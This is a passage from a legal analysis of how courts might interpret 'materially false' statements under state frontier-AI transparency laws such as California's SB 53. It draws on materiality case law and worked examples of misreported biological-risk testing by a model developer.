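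California's courts use a similar test. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), buyers complained that a manufacturer had falsely labelled its locks "Made in U.S.A." They did not allege that the locks were defective or overpriced. The California Supreme Court held that they could sue if they would not have bought the locks without the label. It used the definition in the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, under which a fact is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding what to do. A fact is also material if the speaker knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient considers it important, even if a reasonable person would not.

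The court observed that people may care how a company made a product, such as kosher meat or conflict-free diamonds, even when the result is no different. A customer might likewise care whether a company had tested the model it was selling, even if the test would have come out much the same. The court also reasoned that California's specific ban on false "Made in U.S.A." labels showed that reasonable people attach importance to where a product comes from. A state could similarly argue that the Legislature would not have required summaries of risk assessments in SB 53 if it had thought them unimportant.

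The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) shows how the test works when some readers are experts. The state's Attorney General sued the company and its subsidiary Ethicon because their instructions and marketing for pelvic surgical mesh understated or left out serious risks, including chronic pain. The trial judge counted 275,195 violations of two consumer laws and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each, nearly $344 million in all. The appeal court upheld most of this but struck out almost $42 million for conversations with doctors and at health fairs, because nobody had proved what the company's representatives said.

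Ethicon argued that the trial judge wrongly read documents written for doctors as the general public would. The appeal court agreed that a judge should take the viewpoint of the group a statement is aimed at and consider what that group already knows, but it found that the trial judge had done so. Many doctors knew little about the specific risks of mesh, in part because the products were too new for them to have studied in medical school.

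SB 53 is in the Business and Professions Code, like the two laws under which the state sued Johnson & Johnson, so there is some reason to judge statements under it by the same reader. A recent ruling also suggests that customers can use technical disclosures. In March 2026, a federal judge rejected xAI's request to block a separate California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. According to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, by three partners at the law firm Cooley (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), the judge reasoned that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality and reliability. The ruling was preliminary, and xAI was appealing it as of June.

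Customers pay for quality and reliability, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought the product. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails does not make herself safer by switching to one that is less useful to terrorists, because the terrorists can keep using the first one. She may still want to avoid supporting a careless company. But if her choices set the standard, whether a serious safety error was material would depend largely on how much customers let ethics guide their purchases.

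In the biological-weapons example, a court that presumed safety claims to be material would probably rule for the state. Without the presumption, the state would have to show that reasonable subscribers would have acted differently if they had known about the three weeks, which would probably be difficult. It might be easier to show this for large business customers, especially any with their own rules on biological safety.

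### An official with a decision to make

When people lie to the government, courts usually ask whether the lie could have affected an official decision. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kungys v. United States* (1988). Juozas Kungys became a U.S. citizen in 1954. In 1982 the government tried to take his citizenship away, partly because he had lied about when and where he was born. The Court held that a lie is material if it had a "natural tendency to influence" the immigration service's decisions.

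The Court took this phrase from lower courts, which had long used it for false statements to officials, and traced this use of "material" to the seventeenth-century law of perjury. It presumed that legislators who use a term with a settled legal meaning intend that meaning. A state could therefore argue that "materially false" has its traditional meaning when a developer sends a false report to a state agency.

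The threshold is low enough that a lie may be material even if the truth would most likely have changed nothing. The government does not have to show that the lie probably led to a wrong decision, or even that the truth would probably have led to an investigation. Justice Antonin Scalia considered the probability that the truth would have prompted an investigation and the probability that the investigation would then have uncovered disqualifying facts. He thought it would make little difference whether these were 100 and 20 percent, 51 and 51 percent, or even 30 and 30 percent. Multiplied together, these pairs give a 20 percent, about 26 percent and 9 percent chance that the truth would have exposed the applicant.

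Some lies are still immaterial. In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, Scalia concluded that the government had not shown Kungys's lies about his birth to be material. His true date and place of birth had no bearing on whether he qualified, and nobody had shown that they would have led officials to a fact that did. The government could not rely on the contradiction between the truth and his earlier visa application, because materiality depends on the importance of the true fact.

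Pao and colleagues expect litigants to compare a developer's regulatory filings with its public statements and to sue over any mismatch. If a developer gives one date for a test in a confidential filing and another in its transparency report, at least one date is wrong. But on Scalia's view, the mismatch does not make either date material unless the true date mattered.

The Court read materiality more strictly in *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States* (2016), usually called *Escobar*. Yarushka Rivera, a teenager in Massachusetts, died after a seizure. Her mother and stepfather learned that only one of the five people who had treated her at a mental health clinic was properly licensed. They sued the clinic's owner for defrauding Medicaid, the public health insurance program, by billing for the services of qualified staff. The False Claims Act, which covers fraud on the federal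 government, defines materiality with the same "natural tendency" phrase, but the Court called the standard "demanding".

The government had argued that any violation is material if it would entitle the government to refuse payment. Under that rule, a clinic that had agreed to buy American-made staplers would commit fraud by billing for therapy without disclosing that its staplers were foreign. The Court rejected the rule, saying that a requirement is not material just because the government calls it a condition of payment. Judges should look at what the government does when it knows a requirement has been broken. Regularly paying in full is strong evidence that the requirement is immaterial, while consistently refusing to pay supports materiality. The justices sent the case back but said the family might well have a claim, because licensing rules are so central to mental health care.

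*Escobar* weakens but does not defeat the argument that whatever the AI laws require a developer to disclose must be material. A government contractor may face thousands of rules, and the stapler rule is just one of them. SB 53 lists only a few subjects for the risk summary in a transparency report, so each looks more like the "Made in U.S.A." label that California's legislators singled out. Even if a subject is important, though, not every detail about it has to be.

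Lawyers still disagree about how demanding materiality should be. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a contractor won painting work on Philadelphia infrastructure by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The state got the work it paid for, but the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions because the crime does not require an intent to cause financial loss. The majority responded to the objection that this would turn too many lies into federal crimes partly by saying that materiality is a demanding requirement. But it did not settle what the requirement is, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately to question whether the contractor's promise had been material.

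The bans in the AI laws don't require financial loss either, so developers will argue that the materiality standard should be demanding there too. The argument is weaker than in fraud cases because the AI laws impose only capped civil penalties and have a good-faith exception. A convicted fraudster can go to prison, and the False Claims Act triples the government's damages.

The main difficulty with treating the official as the reader is that the official may have nothing to decide. An immigration officer decides whether to grant citizenship, and Medicaid decides whether to pay a claim, but no official in California, New York or Illinois has to approve a frontier model before its release. The Attorney General decides whether to investigate, but if that were the relevant decision, almost any falsehood about safety would be material, because it would give the Attorney General a reason to investigate.

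The kind of evidence *Escobar* relies on would be scarce for the same reason. Suppose state officials learn that several companies test earlier versions of their models, and do nothing about it for a year. A developer might cite this as proof that the difference between versions is immaterial. But testing an earlier version is not illegal in itself, so the officials may have had nothing to enforce, and their inaction would not show that they accept companies lying about it.

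Under *Kungys*, the developer in the example would probably lose, because the truth would have led an official to ask whether anyone had tested the final model, and no one had. The developer has a better chance under *Escobar*, where the Court said that "minor or insubstantial" noncompliance cannot be material. A rise from 31 to 34 percent may count as minor.

### The safety regulator's staff

Nuclear regulators have dealt with a problem much like the one under the AI laws, in which a company makes false statements in technical documents about an unlikely but potentially catastrophic risk. The Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) was building a nuclear power station at North Anna, Virginia, when excavation exposed a geologic fault. The Atomic Energy Act allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to fine a company for "any material false statement" in a licence application. The Environmental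 Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975) reports that a licensing board first found that VEPCO had made 12 such statements between 1968 and 1973, and fined it $60,000. The Commission later found seven and set the fine at $32,500.

The company appealed, and the Fourth Circuit upheld the Commission's order in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). Both sides agreed that VEPCO had believed its statements, but the Commission had ruled that this was no defence. It had also ruled that information is material if a reasonable member of its staff "should consider" it in doing their job. The Commission applied this test to VEPCO's omissions as well as its statements.

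"Should consider" is a very low threshold. A careful engineer ought to consider many facts that turn out not to matter, and this fault was one of them. Regulators found that the site was stable and that the company could run the plant there without undue risk. In *North Anna Envtl. Coalition v. NRC* (1976), another federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld their conclusion that the inactive fault required no changes to the plant's design. The false statements about the fault were still material, because the staff needed to know about it to decide for themselves whether it was harmless.

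If courts applied this test to the AI laws, the developer in the example would clearly lose, because any expert reviewing a biological-weapons test should consider which version of the model the company tested. The later score of 34 percent would not help the developer, just as VEPCO could not escape its fine by showing that the site was safe.

Federal law, however, required the Commission to ensure that nuclear plants provide "adequate protection" for public health and safety, and the Fourth Circuit relied on that duty when it accepted what it called a "stringent" interpretation. No state agency has to decide that a frontier model is safe. What staff should consider in doing their jobs is reasonably clear at an agency that licenses reactors, but at an office that mainly receives reports, it might be everything. A test that broad would also encourage developers to bury important facts under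 trivial ones, which was Justice Marshall's worry in *TSC*.

The comparison would be much closer if California adopted the mandatory standards and independent testing that the governor's office proposed in November 2026. Officials would then have a defined technical job, and a court could ask what information they needed to do it.

### The investor again

The investor has the advantage of fifty years of case law, and some frontier developers, such as Google's parent company Alphabet, have public shareholders. Such shareholders sometimes care about safety. Pao and colleagues describe an investor suit against General Motors and its self-driving subsidiary Cruise. In 2023, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, and the full story came out only after California suspended the company's permit. In March 2025,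 a federal court allowed key parts of the case to go ahead.

The facts about the accident mattered to investors because Cruise needed a permit to operate. The three AI laws don't require frontier developers to have one, and the penalties are tiny compared with their revenues. An error may cost shareholders almost nothing unless it delays a release, drives away customers or brings expensive lawsuits. In the example, a rise of three points on a test with a limit of 50 would hardly change anyone's estimate of the company's value, so the statement would probably be immaterial.

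Securities law already protects investors. If the AI laws prohibited only statements that would matter to investors, they would add little, and the legislatures presumably wanted to do more. The bans also apply to developers with no public shareholders. A court could imagine a reasonable investor in a private company, but it would be odd if the materiality of a statement about mass-casualty risk depended on what that investor would pay for shares.

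### The informed outsider

No court appears to have used an informed member of the public as the reader in a case like this. The argument for using that reader is based on the laws' purpose, which courts often consider when the text is unclear.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the problem that SB 53 was meant to ease. Policymakers who regulate AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The law is supposed to help by producing more evidence about the risks. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request.

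Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, likewise emphasized public disclosure, trust and accountability. Wiener authored SB 53, which changed after the release but kept the duty to publish a framework.

If the disclosures are meant to inform people outside the company, it makes sense to ask what those people would consider important. They might be academics, journalists, legislative staff or researchers who test AI models. The law also depends on them in practice. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the law for providing no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will therefore have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This criticism also supports choosing an outside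 reader, because a false statement that keeps researchers and reporters from noticing a problem may keep the Attorney General from hearing about it too.

A court could adapt the securities test and ask whether there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable, informed outsider would consider the fact important in judging the risk from a developer's models or how well the developer manages that risk. This would be stricter than the nuclear test, because an outsider such as a researcher should consider many facts that he or she would then judge unimportant. It would still cover an error that did not change the researcher's overall opinion of the developer.

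The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Escobar* that under any understanding of the concept, materiality concerns the "likely or actual behavior" of the recipient. Outsiders act on what they read. They try to repeat a company's tests, publish criticism, advise legislators and send complaints to the Attorney General. Developers would object that these readers, like the state official, have nothing to decide. Outsiders' actions are less definite than a shareholder's vote, and a court that relied on them would have to accept some vagueness.

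They could also object that a court would be inventing this reader after the fact, and that a company facing a $1 million penalty deserves clearer notice. This is a serious problem, particularly in California, where the final version of SB 53 dropped the Attorney General's power to make regulations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. But any other choice of reader would have the same problem, because the law doesn't name one. An outsider who wants to understand catastrophic risk is at least the reader a developer would expect for a document on that subject.

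Choosing an expert reader sometimes helps the developer, because experts know more about how companies work and are harder to mislead. If researchers all knew that developers run long biological tests on a late version instead of the final one, a vague reference to testing "the model" might not mislead them. But a flat statement that the company tested the released model would lead them to believe, wrongly, that this company had been more careful than usual.

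The statement in the example would probably be material to an informed outsider. Extra training on scientific problems is the kind of change that could raise the score, and nobody had checked whether it did. The reassuring result of 34 percent came months after the report, so readers could not have known about it when deciding how far to trust the company's account.

### Where the answers differ

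| Reader | Question | Is the false statement about the test material? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Is it likely to affect a choice about the product? | Probably, if the court presumes that safety claims are material; otherwise probably not |
| Official making a decision | Could it influence the decision? | Probably under *Kungys*; uncertain under *Escobar* |
| Safety regulator's staff | Should a reasonable staff member consider it? | Yes |
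| Investor | Would a reasonable investor consider it important? | Probably not |
| Informed outsider | Would it be important in judging the risk or how well the developer manages it? | Probably |

Most of the disagreement arises because the model turned out to be within the company's limit. Investors and most customers care mainly about what happens to them, and nothing did. Regulators and researchers are trying to work out how dangerous a model is, and they cannot do that if the company misreports which model it tested.

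If the released model had scored 52 percent, the five readers would largely agree. The company's framework would have required it to hold the model back. That would matter to investors because of the lost revenue and to everybody else because of the danger. Even the customer would have a practical reason to care, since the company might withdraw a product she relied on.

Suppose the score stayed at 31 and, after the test, the company changed only how the model formats tables. An informed outsider would probably not think the difference important. Nuclear-style staff might still say they should have considered it, if only to confirm that the change was as small as the company claimed. The choice of reader therefore matters most when a company gives a false account of how it tested a model that turned out to be acceptable.

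### One reader or several

A court can choose different readers for different documents. The case law already points towards the person who receives the statement. *Kungys* concerned statements to a particular decision-making body, and the FTC judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. *Johnson & Johnson* also looked to the target audience, but to decide whether a statement was misleading, not whether it was important.

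For a published framework or transparency report, the informed outsider is the best choice. A confidential filing needs a different reader, because the law keeps it from the public. Suppose a developer tells California's Office of Emergency Services that it monitors all internal use of its most capable model, when it has exempted one research team. The office's staff are the obvious readers of that statement, and they may be quite expert. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined the office.

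"Materially" could mean "in a way that is important to the intended reader" in both public reports and confidential filings, even though their readers differ. That would answer a developer who objects that the same word in the same subsection cannot have two meanings. It would be harder to justify also lowering the threshold for confidential filings, by asking whether the public "would" consider a fact important but only whether officials "should" consider it. A lower threshold would make practical sense, since no journalist or researcher can catch mistakes in those filings. But the three legislatures used one word for both, so a court would need some support in the text to be stricter about confidential filings.

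Blog posts and interviews are harder because their audiences are mixed. An executive might say on a podcast that the company tests every model for biological risk before release. Most listeners would think the company tests the final version, even if specialists would suspect otherwise. What most listeners understood should count in deciding whether the executive misled people. But they may not know whether the difference between versions matters, so a court could reasonably judge that from the informed outsider's perspective.

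## Small probabilities of very large harm

After a court decides which reader's view determines materiality, it must decide how much that reader should care about a harm that will probably never happen. In any given year, a frontier model will most likely not help anyone kill fifty people, so a false statement about the safeguards against that outcome concerns a small chance of a very large harm. Courts in securities cases, as in *Basic*, weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude.

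### A drill hole in Ontario

The method comes from *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co.* (1968), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. According to the opinion, the company drilled an exploratory hole near Timmins, Ontario, in November 1963. The rock held about 1.2 percent copper and more than 8 percent zinc over about 600 feet. Five expert witnesses for the company had never seen or heard of a comparable first hole in that kind of deposit.

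Texas Gulf wanted to buy the surrounding land, so its president ordered the exploration team to keep the results secret. They concealed the hole and deliberately drilled a worthless core away from the ore. Over the next few months, several insiders and people they had allegedly tipped off bought the company's stock. Their combined holdings rose from 1,135 shares to 8,235, plus options on another 12,300. The share price was a little over $17 when drilling began and $58 by the following May, a month after the company announced a strike of at least 25 million tons of ore.

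A single drill hole can't prove there is a mine, because the ore might stop a few yards away. The trial judge thought the test of materiality should be "a conservative one" and dismissed the claims against insiders who had bought early. The appeals court reversed most of those dismissals. It held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing its "indicated probability" and "anticipated magnitude", in light of the company's activity as a whole. A rich mine would be worth so much that the results of the first hole were already material.

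The judges also refused to measure materiality only by the effect on prudent or conservative investors. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not judge the materiality of its safety claims only by their effect on its calmest reasonable readers.

Twenty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court adopted this balance for merger talks in *Basic*. The trial judge had ruled for the company because the talks were not "destined, with reasonable certainty" to produce an agreement. The justices required much less certainty. They agreed with Judge Henry Friendly's earlier opinion that a buyout is the most important event in a small company's life, "to wit, its death". News of one can therefore become material early, even though most such talks fail.

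The Court also said that evidence such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations helps show how probable a merger is, while the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the share price help show how much it would matter. For an AI model, test results and near misses might help show how probable an attack is, and the number of people it could reach might help show how serious it would be.

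The justices sent the case back without deciding whether Basic's talks were material. In *Levinson v. Basic Inc* (1989), the Sixth Circuit reversed the judgment for the company and returned the case to the trial court.

### The balance as a formula

The simplest way to write the balance is as an expected loss:

expected loss = p × L

Here p is the probability that the event happens within some period, such as a year, and L is the loss if it does. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of $500,000.

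The courts did not adopt this formula. "Balancing" need not mean multiplying, and neither opinion gives a total above which a fact becomes material. *Texas Gulf* does give a sense of scale by referring to the company's activity as a whole, since $500,000 matters a great deal to a corner shop but hardly at all to an oil company. The company's activity provides no such scale for catastrophic risk, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

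Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *Texas Gulf*, the court said insiders did not have to share their educated guesses, only the "basic facts", so that outsiders could apply their own expertise. A court hearing a case about a safety report could likewise ask what an informed reader would have concluded from the true test results, without having to determine the probability of a catastrophe itself.

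### The size of the risk and the size of the error

The product p × L shows how serious a risk is. How much a false statement about that risk matters is a different question, and the formula for it is:

effect of the error = (p_true − p_stated) × L

p_true is the probability an informed reader would estimate from the true facts, p_stated is the probability the same reader would estimate from the company's statement, and L is still the loss if the event happens. If the company made its model sound more dangerous than it is, the result is negative, but a large negative result is still a large error. If the company misdescribed how bad the event would be, L would also have to change.

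The courts in *Texas Gulf* and *Basic* had little reason to separate the two questions. Anyone who believed Basic's denials would have put the chance of an imminent merger close to zero. With p_stated that low, the effect of the error nearly equaled the merger's whole expected value.

Someone who reads a transparency report already knows that the model carries some risk, so the model's total expected harm can be very different from the expected harm that a misstatement hides. A report on an extremely dangerous model may contain a harmless mistake, such as naming the wrong database. That mistake leaves p_true equal to p_stated, so it hides no expected harm, however large the possible loss. A report on a fairly safe model may contain a mistake that makes the model look several times safer than it is.

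### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer sends its model 10,000 requests for help with biological weapons. The developer states in its transparency report that the safeguards stopped 99 percent of them, but they actually stopped 95 percent. That four-percentage-point difference means 500 requests got through instead of 100, which is five times as many.

Suppose an informed reader who believed the report would put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, and that this chance rises in proportion to the failures. A reader who knew the true figure would then put it at 5 in 100,000, an increase of 4 in 100,000. If the catastrophe would cost $1 billion, about the smallest amount of property damage that counts under the AI laws, the expected loss rises by $40,000 a year. If it would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss rises by $40 million a year.

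Those two results differ by a factor of a thousand, and the other assumptions matter just as much. A persistent attacker may be able to ask a hundred times. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 63 percent. At 5 percent per attempt, it is 99 percent. The error multiplies the danger by only about 1.6 because the safeguards were already weak against this attacker.

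Another attacker might need answers to three different questions and get one try at each. The chance of getting all three answers is 1 in a million if 1 percent of requests get through and 125 in a million if 5 percent do, so the same error multiplies this attacker's chance of success by 125.

| Assumption | Reader's estimate, per 100,000 years | Added yearly loss, $1 billion harm | Added yearly loss, $1 trillion harm |
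|---|---|---|---|
| Risk rises in step with failures | 1 → 5 | $40,000 | $40 million |
| Attacker can try 100 times | 1 → 1.6 | $6,000 | $6 million |
| Attacker needs three answers, one try each | 1 → 125 | $1.24 million | $1.24 billion |
| In step, but starting risk 100 times lower | 0.01 → 0.05 | $400 | $400,000 |
| In step, but starting risk 100 times higher | 100 → 500 | $4 million | $4 billion |

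The same false sentence is therefore worth anything from $400 to $4 billion a year, depending on numbers nobody can prove. Each side's expert witness could reach almost any total by choosing the assumptions. A judge should be wary of a materiality argument that depends on such a total.

The fivefold difference in failures is much firmer because it comes from the developer's own records. It is good evidence that the error was material, since a researcher would want to know why five times as many dangerous requests got through. But a ratio can also mislead. A drop from 99.9999 to 99.9995 percent is also a fivefold increase in failures, yet in a test of this size it would amount to less than one request. A court needs to consider the ratio together with the level of risk, even if it can describe that level only roughly.

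### Does every error become material?

A developer could object that, under this method, "materially" would exclude hardly any errors about catastrophic risk. If L is $1 trillion, an error that changes the reader's estimate of the probability by one in a million changes the expected loss by $1 million. If the reader counts human extinction among the possible losses, the change could be almost any amount. But the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Basic* that the materiality requirement exists "to filter out essentially useless information".

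Part of this objection confuses the risk with the error. The name of the wrong database is still immaterial when the stakes are enormous.

p_true should be the reader's estimate given the fact the company misstated, leaving aside the discovery that the company was dishonest. Otherwise, a prosecutor could argue that every lie changes the estimate, since a company that lies about its databases may also be lying about its safeguards. Accepting that argument would make every deliberate falsehood material, which is very close to the rule that *Basic* rejected.

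The objection is still strong for errors that change the estimate slightly. Suppose a report exaggerates the size of a test by 1 percent, and knowing the truth would raise an informed reader's estimate of the annual risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1.001 in 100,000. For a $1 trillion harm, that increases the expected harm by $10,000 a year, but nobody's estimate is precise enough for the reader to notice the change.

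This suggests that a court should require the error to change the estimate appreciably, however large L is. Experts who disagree about the risk by a factor of a hundred will not care about an error of a tenth of a percent, but they may well care about one of a factor of five. The requirement also fits the securities test, under which the truth must have "significantly altered" the total mix. Its weakness is that it can miss small errors that add up. Ten errors that each make a risk look 10 percent smaller will together make it look about a third of its real size, so a court should consider related errors together.

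A court could instead ask whether the error bears on a decision that someone could make, which would give the expected loss a point of comparison. Suppose an extra safeguard would remove the whole risk in the worked example and would cost $30 million a year. With a $1 trillion harm, the published figure implies an expected loss of $10 million, so the safeguard looks too expensive. The true figure implies $50 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. With a $1 billion harm, the expected loss is $10,000 or $50,000, and the safeguard costs far more than it would save under either figure.

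But this would exclude too much if it were a strict requirement. *TSC* did not require the truth to change anyone's vote, and most outsiders who read a safety report have no safeguard they could buy. If the court also counted decisions such as writing a critical article or complaining to the Attorney General, the requirement would exclude very little. It is more useful as a guide to whether a shift is appreciable.

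Developers would find it easiest to follow a limit based on thresholds they set themselves. If the framework in the worked example forbids releasing any model whose safeguards stop less than 97 percent of dangerous requests, the error hides a breach of the company's own rule, just as reporting a bioweapons score of 51 percent as 49 does. The company would then have little basis for claiming that it had no warning.

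If the framework sets the threshold at 90 percent instead, both figures pass. On a strict version of this limit, the developer could report 99 percent when the true figure was 91 percent, which means nine times as many failures as reported, and the error would be immaterial. A developer with no numerical thresholds could never make a material error, which would reward companies for writing vague frameworks. *Basic* also warned against making any single fact decisive.

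The best rule is therefore probably that an error is material only if it appreciably shifts an informed reader's estimate, and crossing a threshold is strong evidence that it did. High stakes still count under this rule, as they did for Friendly, so an error about mass casualties can be material when the same error about a billing system would not be. Higher stakes reduce the amount of evidence needed, but they don't make an irrelevant fact relevant.

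This rule covers statements about the level of risk. It fits less well when a large developer falsely claims to have complied with its framework, since that claim may matter even if it barely changes readers' estimate of the danger.

### Weak evidence and Matrixx v. Siracusano

Evidence of danger is often weak at first, and a company may believe it means nothing. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), investors alleged that Matrixx had received such evidence about Zicam Cold Remedy, a nasal spray and gel that made up about 70 percent of its sales. They said the company had misled them by not disclosing that customers had lost their sense of smell.

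In 1999, a neurologist told Matrixx about a cluster of such patients, including at least one who had not had a cold. By September 2003, a doctor at the University of Colorado had seen ten more. He and a colleague prepared a conference poster about them, but Matrixx told the doctor he could not use the product's name. Nine people had sued by February 2004. Meanwhile, the company said Zicam was "poised for growth" and predicted that company revenue would rise by 50 percent, then raised the forecast to 80 percent.

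After the press reported a federal inquiry, Matrixx announced that claims of a link were "completely unfounded and misleading". A few days later, the television program *Good Morning America* covered the story and the share price fell almost 24 percent in a day, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2011). Matrixx then convened a panel of experts, which found too little evidence to say whether Zicam caused the problem.

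Matrixx argued that reports of harm are immaterial unless they are statistically significant. A result is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as striking less than 5 percent of the time. The company was reasonable to raise the possibility of chance. Its lawyer, Jonathan Hacker, told the justices that the investors had identified at most 23 reports among millions of products sold, and that people with colds are especially likely to lose their sense of smell whether or not they use the product.

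At the U.S. Supreme Court's oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan asked Hacker about an imaginary company that sells only contact lens solution. Hundreds of thousands of people use it and ten go blind. Three of the ten had each borrowed one lens and lost sight only in the eye they wore it in. Ten cases might not be statistically significant, but she asked whether Hacker would keep using the product and whether an investor would want to know. He said there would be no basis for concern without more facts. The three borrowed-lens cases are evidence of a cause, which a simple count of cases would miss.

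The Court unanimously ruled for the investors. According to Gibson Dunn's lawyers, the justices reasoned mainly that statistically significant data may not exist when a harm is rare or subtle, and that doctors and drug regulators often act without such data, so reasonable investors sometimes will too. The ruling came before any trial, so the justices assumed the investors' allegations were true and did not find that Zicam had harmed anyone.

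The decision does not make every complaint material. The Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders* (2011) quotes the Court's statement that "something more is needed" than the mere existence of reports. That "something more" can come from the reports' "source, content, and context". In this case, the reports came from specialists, some described symptoms in detail, and they concerned the company's most important product.

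Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* reads the case more narrowly. On its account, the question was whether the reports would matter to an investor, since they might lead to regulation or expensive lawsuits, and not whether Zicam caused loss of smell. Chief Justice John Roberts had gone further at oral argument, suggesting that even a psychic's baseless warning would be material if it made the stock fall by 20 percent.

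That reasoning is of little use under the AI laws if the reader is an informed outsider. An outsider judging a model's danger has no reason to care about a baseless rumour, even one that frightens the market. But the Court's point about doctors and regulators applies well, because they were also judging whether something was dangerous, and they used evidence short of statistical proof.

### Tests with few trials

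Small safety tests raise the same problem. Suppose a developer runs a difficult biological-weapons test 20 times and the model never gives dangerous help. A model that gave such help 10 percent of the time would still pass all 20 trials about 12 percent of the time, assuming the trials are independent. A clean result from 20 trials is therefore only weak evidence that the model rarely gives dangerous help.

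Suppose that an older model had no failures in 20 trials and the new one had three in 20. If the models were equally safe and three failures fell at random among the 40 trials, all three would land on the same model 23 percent of the time. The difference is not statistically significant, but under *Matrixx* that alone would not make a false report of zero failures immaterial. The court would also want to know what happened in the three trials. An expert would care a great deal if the model gave a complete and correct method each time, but might not if it gave garbled answers that a strict grader marked as failures.

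The developer could reasonably report that the difference was not statistically significant. It should be more careful about saying that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg drew the same distinction at the *Matrixx* oral argument, observing that scientists who "can't say yes" and "can't say no" have not called a claim completely unfounded.

Small samples can also help a developer. If the test in the worked example had used 100 requests instead of 10,000, a result of 95 percent would be compatible with a real success rate from about 89 to 98 percent. An informed reader would have put less weight on the published 99 percent, so learning the true result would have changed her estimate less. This applies only if the developer disclosed the size of the test. If it published "99 percent" alone, readers may have assumed that the figure came from thousands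 of requests, and omitting the sample size might mislead them more than the false percentage did.

A developer may also dispute a result. An outside evaluator might conclude that a model gives real help with a pathogen, while the developer's own biologists think the evaluator graded the answers badly. The developer can reject the finding and publish its reasons. But if it reports that every evaluator found the model safe, its belief that this one was mistaken does not make the misstatement immaterial. As with the doctors in *Matrixx*, the court should ask how expert the evaluator was, how specific the finding was, and how much it would have changed an informed reader's view of the risk.

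## General assurances and specific claims

An error can change an informed reader's estimate of the risk only if the developer's statement was specific enough to be wrong. If a company writes that it takes safety extremely seriously, and a reader later learns that its safety team was understaffed, it is hard to identify a fact the company misstated. Lawyers call such statements puffery, meaning they are too vague or promotional for a reasonable reader to rely on.

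The puffery defence is an argument about materiality. In a ruling on BP's safety claims before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2012) explained that no reasonable investor would consider vague optimism important, and that investors are too sophisticated to rely on it in place of specific facts. Judges usually leave materiality for trial, but they often dismiss claims based on puffery at the start of a case, so a developer accused of misleading the public will probably try this defence first.

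The rule assumes, perhaps wrongly, that readers don't rely on empty statements. Christine Polek, an economic consultant, questions this assumption in *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud* (2026), citing research in which share prices rose after companies made their first substantive disclosures about AI in annual reports. But because those disclosures were substantive, the research is weak evidence that anyone relies on empty ones.

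### The questions courts ask

The most important question is whether anyone could check the statement. Polek gives the example of the maker of Invisalign dental aligners, which called China a "great growth market". A federal appeals court treated this as ordinary corporate optimism because no sales figure would clearly prove it false.

Courts also ask whether the company was describing a present fact or a hope, and whether it used a term with a fixed meaning. Context matters too. "Our safeguards work well" is vague in a launch announcement, but less so when a journalist has just asked whether the company fixed a particular flaw, because listeners will take it as a yes.

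A specific statement can still be true, or false only about something trivial. Investors sued the software company GitLab over several statements, including one that it already had 14 AI features available to customers. That number could be checked, but the judge dismissed the case, partly because the investors had not shown that GitLab's statements were false.

Three cases about safety or security show how judges have separated general assurances from specific claims. In each, the judge was deciding whether the case could continue, so had to assume the alleged facts were true. A statement that "survived" is one the plaintiffs could keep suing over. In these rulings, no judge found that a company had lied.

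### SolarWinds and its security page

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Hackers tampered with its main product and used it to break into customers' systems, including those of federal agencies. After the company disclosed the attack in December 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued it and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown.

SolarWinds claimed in a "Security Statement" on its website that it had strong password protections and good access controls. But in an internal assessment in 2019, the company found only two of 43 access controls from a federal cybersecurity standard "in place", according to The Stack's *Court sustains fraud charges against SolarWinds CISO over materially misleading security statement*. It rated none of the controls for identifying and authenticating users as in place.

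In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer let the SEC's claims about this page proceed. McDermott Will & Emery's *SEC Faces Headwinds in SolarWinds Cybersecurity Litigation* quotes his conclusion that the company "fell way short of even basic requirements of corporate cybersecurity health". He analysed only the passages on passwords and access controls in depth, but let the claims about the rest of the page proceed too.

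SolarWinds had also praised its security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts. Engelmayer dismissed the claims based on those statements as "corporate puffery", according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds Fall*. The company, the subject and the alleged failings were the same as for the security page, so the difference was how specific the statements were. A reader could check the security page against the company's actual passwords, but a general remark about the importance of security offered little to check.

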